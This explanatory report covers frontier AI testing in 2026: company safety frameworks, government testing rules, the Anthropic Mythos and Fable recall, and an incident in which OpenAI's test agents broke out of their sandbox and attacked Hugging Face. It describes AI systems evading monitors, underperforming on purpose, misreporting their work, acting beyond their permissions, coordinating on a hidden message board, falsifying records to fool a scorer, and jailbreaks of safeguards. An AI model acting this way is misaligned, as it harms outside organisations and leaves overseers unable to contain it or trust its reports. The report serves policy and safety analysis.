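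But models were starting to do well on the tests. The biology benchmark LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments", which hold that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm, "will fail over the next year". Once a model scores high on a test, the company can no longer use that test to show that the model is safe, although the score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

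OpenAI's 2026 documents show that the argument has changed, at least for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol was capable at hacking with the blocking switched off, so OpenAI had to rely on its safeguards. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) began by stating that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, then dealt mostly with protections.

This makes the company much more dependent on red-teaming. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers give it every help they can. If it still fails, an attacker with less skill and worse tools will probably fail too. To show that safeguards hold, testers have to look for any way past them that a future attacker might find, and some attackers will have more time. A missed jailbreak also does more damage when the model can hack at an expert level. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested for its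 2025 trends report, so developers mostly have to argue that jailbreaks will be too slow or expensive to use, which is harder to test than whether one exists.

The model itself may also try to get past the safeguards. Shlegeris compares this problem to a bank's, which expects a few dishonest tellers and makes it hard for any teller to steal. Chan answered "not at all" when asked in early 2025 whether the field was ready to rely on tests of such controls.

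### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. Under the framework, a model is Critical in this area if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a broad goal

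Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that failed to meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, because waiting for certainty would have meant developing a possibly Critical model under weaker controls for several more weeks.

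Later in August, the company disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it secured and red-teamed the training environments. Monitoring every step of a model's tool use would add about 20% to the computing cost of running it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final classification, made on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had included some of the answers, so staff built another version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, that had become public more recently. On this version, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used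 two flaws that nobody had reported.

The most important evidence came from expert-led tests. Astra attacked a well-protected browser and built a web page that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI cautiously treated Astra as meeting the threshold, so the model needed safeguards against both malicious users and its own unauthorised actions. The threshold requires success against "many" systems, and these expert tests covered one browser and one operating system, so a company could have argued that Astra hadn't quite met it.

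The main figure on malicious use was Astra's refusal rate on a set of hacking jailbreaks, which was 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring are supposed to catch much of what the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers at first, and planned a wider programme for defenders later.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and used the surrounding security systems as bait. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. *Path to Astra* doesn't say how many tests there were. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be about 3%. A newer model may also be better at recognising bait. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about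 half as often as by Sol.

Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI responded that Astra did this mostly when instructed to, and that it committed fewer violations than Sol in alignment tests.

The release thus depended heavily on Astra not trying to evade its monitors, since it evidently could. Monitoring is meant to protect people if the alignment tests are wrong, so those tests matter more when a model can evade it. The framework doesn't specify how much monitoring a company may lose for better alignment scores, so OpenAI's managers had to decide, and they released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, but the framework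 gives outsiders no vote.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. She said it also sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

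Neither fault is a capability, so the usual thresholds for biology, hacking or AI self-improvement don't set a limit for either one. Jain instead compared the model with the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, which makes that release the standard even if it wasn't safe enough.

OpenAI also chose which setbacks would stop a release. It put GPT-6 Astra on sale even though it was harder to monitor than Sol, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. The choice seems reasonable, because a model that deceives users in ordinary work is already doing harm, while one that evades monitors when told to may never do so unprompted. But nobody outside the company could have predicted the choice from the framework. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman described withholding GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

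OpenAI hopes to continue training from the same base model. This saves money but can weaken the test. Suppose a test catches a deceptive model 80% of the time, and the company submits five retrained versions that are all still deceptive. If each has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The company could prevent this by holding back some tests until it has chosen a final version, or by having auditors devise new ones.

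### Safety cases

A test score can justify a release only as part of an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are facts that would make part of the argument fail. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

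OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as something to work towards. Its guidelines cover training but not release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

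In this simplified, invented example, the main claim is that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet | Earlier versions of the model try to break out and fail | A route that none of them tried |
| If it gets out, staff will stop it in time | Staged escapes, with the time taken to stop each one | The model knows how to avoid the monitor |
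| It rarely tries to get out | Bait tests and records of earlier runs | The model recognises the bait |

A real defeater for the top row had turned up eight days before the proposal. A model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

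If staff had treated each test separately, they might have fixed the DNS fault, rerun the containment test and carried on. With a safety case, they would also have to ask which other claims had relied on the model being offline. For example, if the model could look things up during testing, some of the evidence in the bottom row might be worthless too.

OpenAI's guidelines would make some of this evidence harder to ignore. They recommend that developers set limits on how often a model may recognise tests, and stop if the model exceeds them. Developers should store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can edit later. The programs that score a model in training shouldn't see its written reasoning, since this could teach the model to hide its intentions. Before a run, staff should write down their objections, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have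 to approve the run.

Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a huge improvement if OpenAI followed it, though still not enough for a sufficiently advanced model. He would ideally give the board and ordinary technical staff a say, so that approval doesn't depend on one level of management. He also wants attempts to break the rules to count as incidents even when safeguards prevent them. Otherwise, better containment would reduce the number of recorded incidents without making the model less likely to attempt them.

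### A review before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Staff must complete a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Models train without live internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models try to escape or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. During internal deployment, employees can let a model use the internet, Slack and the company's code, so isolation offers much less protection and alignment matters more. Customers get access only at the last stage.

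If something goes wrong during research, a "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家, but giving the order may take much longer. In August, OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then had another 30 minutes to check whether it was a false alarm before they had to pause the work. An agent could do a lot in that time, which could be up to an hour. The September guidelines recommend alerts that pause a run automatically, without waiting for staff to check them.

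Reviewing a model at several stages should correct some of the weakness of single tests, because each stage produces new evidence. In July, OpenAI's staff found new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how they paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. The failures never reached customers, but they did reach the company's own systems, where some of the worst accidents could happen.

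In its post on measuring alignment, OpenAI says it now combines fixed tests with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. It plans to make its auditor agents a core source of evidence for safety cases. Recent tests for GPT-6.2 also check whether models mislead users or exceed their permissions, the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

More evidence helps only if someone is willing to conclude from it that the model isn't ready. The staff who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and they can find a plausible answer to most objections. The November post says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, but doesn't require it to. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting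 the framework, so the company could still make that review compulsory.

Apollo's project at OpenAI comes closest to giving an outsider the job of defeating a safety case, since the four claims it will test have the same structure as the example above. But even if Apollo finds that a claim is false, it can't stop a training run or a release.

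## What do laws and governments require of testing?

Apollo can't stop a release at OpenAI, but some governments could. Governments' rules differ on four points: whether the developer must test a model, whether anyone outside the company must test it, whether the developer must disclose the results, and whether a bad result can stop the release.

### Red-teaming as a legal duty in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models to red-team them. The Act calls these general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is one. The duty, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. Companies must also track and report serious incidents.

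The Act doesn't specify how hard testers should try or who they should be. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that covers much of this. The Code is voluntary, but under *Article 55*, a company that follows neither it nor an approved European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. CSET considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

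The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers several problems that can make a clean test result misleading. Testers should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and should reduce the risk that the model underperforms on purpose. They also need suitable access, including to versions with few safeguards, and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 working days for most evaluations. But a company can follow the Code by using state-of-the-art methods and still miss a hidden objective, because these methods aren't very good at finding one.

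Companies that sign the Code also promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip this if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already met the Code's requirements. Whether a model is similarly safe depends partly on how the two compare on benchmarks.

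Both exemptions could matter. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than the model before it, and comparing the two models' scores on capability benchmarks might not have revealed that. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so a company could truthfully report that it had looked for one and failed to find one.

The public sees less of the results than the regulator does. Signatories send a full report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They publish a summary only if doing so helps assess or reduce the risks, and Article 55 keeps trade secrets confidential.

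### What the Commission can do with a bad result

No EU official has to approve a model before it goes on sale. Companies that follow the Code should go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable under criteria they write themselves.

Afterwards, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A company can recall a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

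So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. If the answers about a model are inadequate, the AI Office can go on to evaluate the model.

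*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI had disclosed about Astra.

These are good questions, but the companies answer them themselves. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

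The Commission is building its own secure test environments, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each works 45 weeks a year, the unit has about 1,600 person-weeks. Apollo's project at OpenAI takes about 100, so the unit could carry out roughly 16 investigations of that size a year if its staff did nothing else.

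### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test frontier models, but three states have passed laws on the subject. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

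SB 53 therefore gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. It doesn't set a minimum amount of red-teaming, require an outsider to do any, or give the state a direct power to block a release. A modest framework is easier to comply with than an ambitious one, so companies have a reason to promise less. Publication partly offsets this, because customers, journalists and rivals can see how little a company has promised.

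An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu object that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's focus on catastrophic risk but dropped the outside determination of safety and the required ability to shut a model down. They give SB 53 the worst rating of the seven texts they examined most closely, because checking a claim about catastrophic capabilities would take more access than outsiders normally have. They also list civil penalties among the provisions dropped, which overstates the change, since SB 53 still has some.

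Two other California bills concern who does the checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. As first introduced, neither bill would require developers to hire a certifier or auditor.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which could help catch companies that publish good rules and don't follow them. But an auditor can confirm, without attacking the model, that a company ran all the tests it promised. The usefulness of these audits will depend on whether auditors can run or repeat tests themselves.

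### Voluntary testing in Washington

At the federal level, President Trump chose a voluntary system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, says that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It directs agencies to draw up a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the framework doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

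An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The difference matters if officials want to do more than run existing tests, because developing a new attack on a layered defence, as FAR.AI did, takes time. Thirty days leaves some room for that and for retesting a repair, but not much.

The public can't see how the government's framework works. In September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process for reviewing frontier models. The order provides for classified benchmarks, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, and officials have good reason to keep those secret, since publishing questions about weapons or hacking could help attackers and spoil the test. But this doesn't explain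 why the government should hide which models qualify or what happens after a bad result.

In September, Trump and six technology companies also agreed to a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither the accord nor the June order gives anyone a legal right to test a model without its developer's consent.

### Britain and China

The UK's AISI is one of the most experienced government testers, but developers cooperate with it by choice. AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and it had no legal power to delay the release.

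A voluntary arrangement may give the tester more access. OpenAI might have been less willing to show AISI the details of its safeguards if AISI could have used them as grounds for a fine. But a voluntary arrangement also makes AISI depend on the goodwill of the companies it criticises.

China requires testing before release, though mostly for different harms. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. A technical standard published in 2024 requires testers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

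The limit on needless refusals is sensible, but a model can pass the first test with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. A regulator might tolerate that rate for most of the harms the standard lists, such as forbidden political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The same pass mark would be far too weak for instructions to make a pathogen. Clear pass marks make a rule easy to enforce, but they work only for failures common enough to measure with a thousand questions.

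### The Mythos and Fable case

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model, apparently because of a red-team finding. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. The general public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, and selected partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had red-teamed Fable 5 for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) reports that a source told Axios the government had approved Fable's release.

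Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 1 pm on 12 June, officials told Anthropic to withdraw the models within 90 minutes or face licensing restrictions, according to Axios's source. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

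News agencies that saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but cited laws on civilian technology that foreign military intelligence could use (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick named the danger without explaining why these models posed it. The link to the jailbreak comes mainly from Anthropic, and the government never published its evidence.

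Anthropic argued that the finding revealed hardly any danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the attack was the uninformative kind that works as well on harmless models as on dangerous ones. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

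The government's caution is easier to defend than its method. On 12 June, officials couldn't rule out that a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one, and it is easier to restore a withdrawn model than to undo a serious cyberattack. But a licence requirement for foreigners was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The order's legal basis was also doubtful, since export-control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access to a model that stays on American servers. One of them said the department had never used this power before.

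Just ten days earlier, Trump's order had ruled out licensing, but only under its own framework. Lutnick relied instead on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A voluntary testing scheme thus did not protect Anthropic from a compulsory decision under another law.

On 26 June, the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If other models already offered the same help, the filter inconvenienced many programmers while barely making hacking harder. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

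Anthropic agreed to some conditions when the US lifted its export ban on Mythos and Fable. It would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' account in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Anthropic says it also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both.

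### How bad does a jailbreak have to be?

The dispute was largely about whether a minor jailbreak justified a national recall, and nobody had an agreed scale for deciding. Anthropic has started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
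- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover or obtain it

The Amazon finding scores low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably low on the second. But Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which takes hardly any skill, so it could score high on the third. Anthropic hadn't explained in June how to combine the four scores. Adding them up would be a mistake, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new isn't dangerous, however easy it is to use.

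A shared scale would also help the companies. After the Anthropic episode, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first gave it only to vetted partners. Sam Altman said he favoured extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

### Proposals before the new Congress

Several proposals would replace this improvisation with a statute. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced one of them, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before releasing or substantially modifying them, along with information about how the models were trained and tested for safety. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological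 and radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30.

A developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the NSA didn't finish in time. This stops a slow agency from blocking releases indefinitely, but a shortage of testers would lead to approval by default. The abilities MeriTalk lists don't include a model's tendency to deceive users or exceed its permissions, the problem that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

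The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in June, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover development and internal use. The NSA's reviews would come too late to prevent harm that a model causes on the company's own servers.

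Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, is a set of principles without legislative text. It would have NIST set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) cites a committee aide's suggestion that officials with national security expertise could test for weapons, while outsiders might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The framework leaves penalties for later negotiation.

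Anthropic has drafted its own bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which would require large developers to test for serious risks and publish reports on new models. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

The draft would make it very hard to stop a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would then have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Lutnick's letter would not have been possible under these rules, which is presumably part of why they appeal to Anthropic. The draft would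 also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting, so its effect would depend on whether it was stricter than the laws it replaced.

The midterm elections in November improved the prospects for some of this. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of attempts to have AI build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't yet agreed to the changes.

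None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in January, so supporters of the American AI Security Act will probably have to introduce it again. They will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Gottheimer mainly argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. A company can refuse a voluntary test, and the one with the worst model has the strongest reason to. FAR.AI found enormous differences between companies' safeguards, which suggests that it matters which companies refuse. A rule that applied to every company would also reduce the advantage of skipping tests that rivals carry out.

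He adds that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's part. This is convincing for nuclear weapons or state hacking, where the relevant knowledge is classified, but less convincing for deception and other misbehaviour by the model, which private groups such as Apollo have studied for years.

AEI argues for starting with transparency because detailed rules can't keep up with changes in AI. A test that is hard when legislators write it may be trivial by the time a regulator enforces it. This is a good reason to keep particular benchmarks and pass marks out of statutes, but a law can require independent testing without specifying the tests. The EU does this to some extent by putting a general duty in the Act and the methods in a Code that is easier to revise.

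Mandatory tests would also stop harmless models. Suppose that two of every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and that a test catches 80% of these but wrongly fails 5% of the rest. For every 100 models tested, it would stop an average of 1.6 dangerous ones and 4.9 harmless ones, so about three quarters of the models it stopped would be safe to release. A month of retesting may be justified to prevent a catastrophe, but companies would object much more strongly to permanent withdrawal, and so would their customers, including those who use the models to fix vulnerabilities.

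Customers or courts might also take a government approval as proof of safety, which a test can't provide. To avoid this, an official report could state only what the testers looked for, how hard they tried and what they found.

Critics can also point out that giving officials broader power to block models could invite political abuse. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this dispute influenced Lutnick's letter, but a company that had just fallen out with the government had to accept an unexplained order within hours.

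I think this is the most serious objection, but it is a stronger argument against unlimited discretion than against compulsory testing. The June episode happened without a testing law. Officials used a trade statute that didn't require them to publish a standard of evidence or persuade a judge first. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

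### The rules compared

| Rules | Must the developer test? | Must an outsider test? | Must anyone disclose results? | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, including adversarial tests | Under the Code, with two exemptions | To the AI Office; public summaries where needed | No approval beforehand; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | As its own published framework provides | No | Public summary | No direct power |
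| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As its own published framework provides | No | Similar to California | No direct power |
| Illinois SB 315 | As its own safety framework provides | Audits from 2028 | Transparency and incident reporting | Depends mainly on the developer |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | No; government access is voluntary | Framework is confidential | Not under the order, though officials used export controls |
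| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary outside auditors | No legal duty | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No; AISI tests by agreement | No | No |
| China | Yes, for services that could influence opinion | The regulator reviews the filing | To the regulator | Yes |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Must share its safety tests | Yes, the NSA | To the NSA | Yes, unless the NSA misses its deadline |
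| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Independent audits | Incident reports | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Cantwell's framework (no bill text) | Follow NIST standards | Yes, government and outside groups | Public disclosure of risks | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Yes | Yes, registered evaluators | Public reports | Only through a federal judge |

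## What did the incidents of 2026 show about testing?

Several tests caused harm in 2026, even though laws and safety frameworks treat testing as a way to prevent it. In the most serious case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. According to the company's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and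 to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

Agents had been acting outside their permitted limits since the spring. In May, during training, some that couldn't get the files they needed began leaving each other notes in a shared internal store of software packages. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed part of this at about the same time. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the test and to an improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop.

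On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it went down. Staff discovered the break-in the next day, took the store offline, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The incident response leaders still didn't know that the agents had a message board, or why that mattered.

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. On 8 July, some got back onto the internet and one set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. These agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face’s servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its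 computing infrastructure and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity from another ExploitGym run. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because of the break-in, which is how OpenAI learned that the attackers were its own agents (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

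That was on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and 23 days after OpenAI's staff decided not to stop the June run. The company told the public the next day.

### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents were trying to get a good score, not to damage Hugging Face. They disagree about what the agents were looking for there. OpenAI concluded that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

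The investigators' explanation fits the evidence better. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent confident that its task was impossible had little reason to steal a solution.

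The agents didn't need the answers either. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string of characters proving it had broken in. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the right string for any task without breaking in. They didn't submit these strings because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any string they hadn't obtained by breaking in. Instead, they attacked another company to learn how to get past this check. OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could apparently have cheated successfully on the first night.

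This was metagaming, or reasoning about the grading, and in this case it also led agents to tamper with the evidence. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote about fooling the scorer but never about fooling people.

The investigators' evidence has limits. They were on site only briefly, and AI agents did much of the reading of about 1,300 transcripts. Seven hundred agents may also have had more than one motive. OpenAI excluded the events of May and its own response from the investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were aware while drafting that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

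### Other tests that reached real systems

The attack prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet from misconfigured cybersecurity tests and got into real organisations' systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

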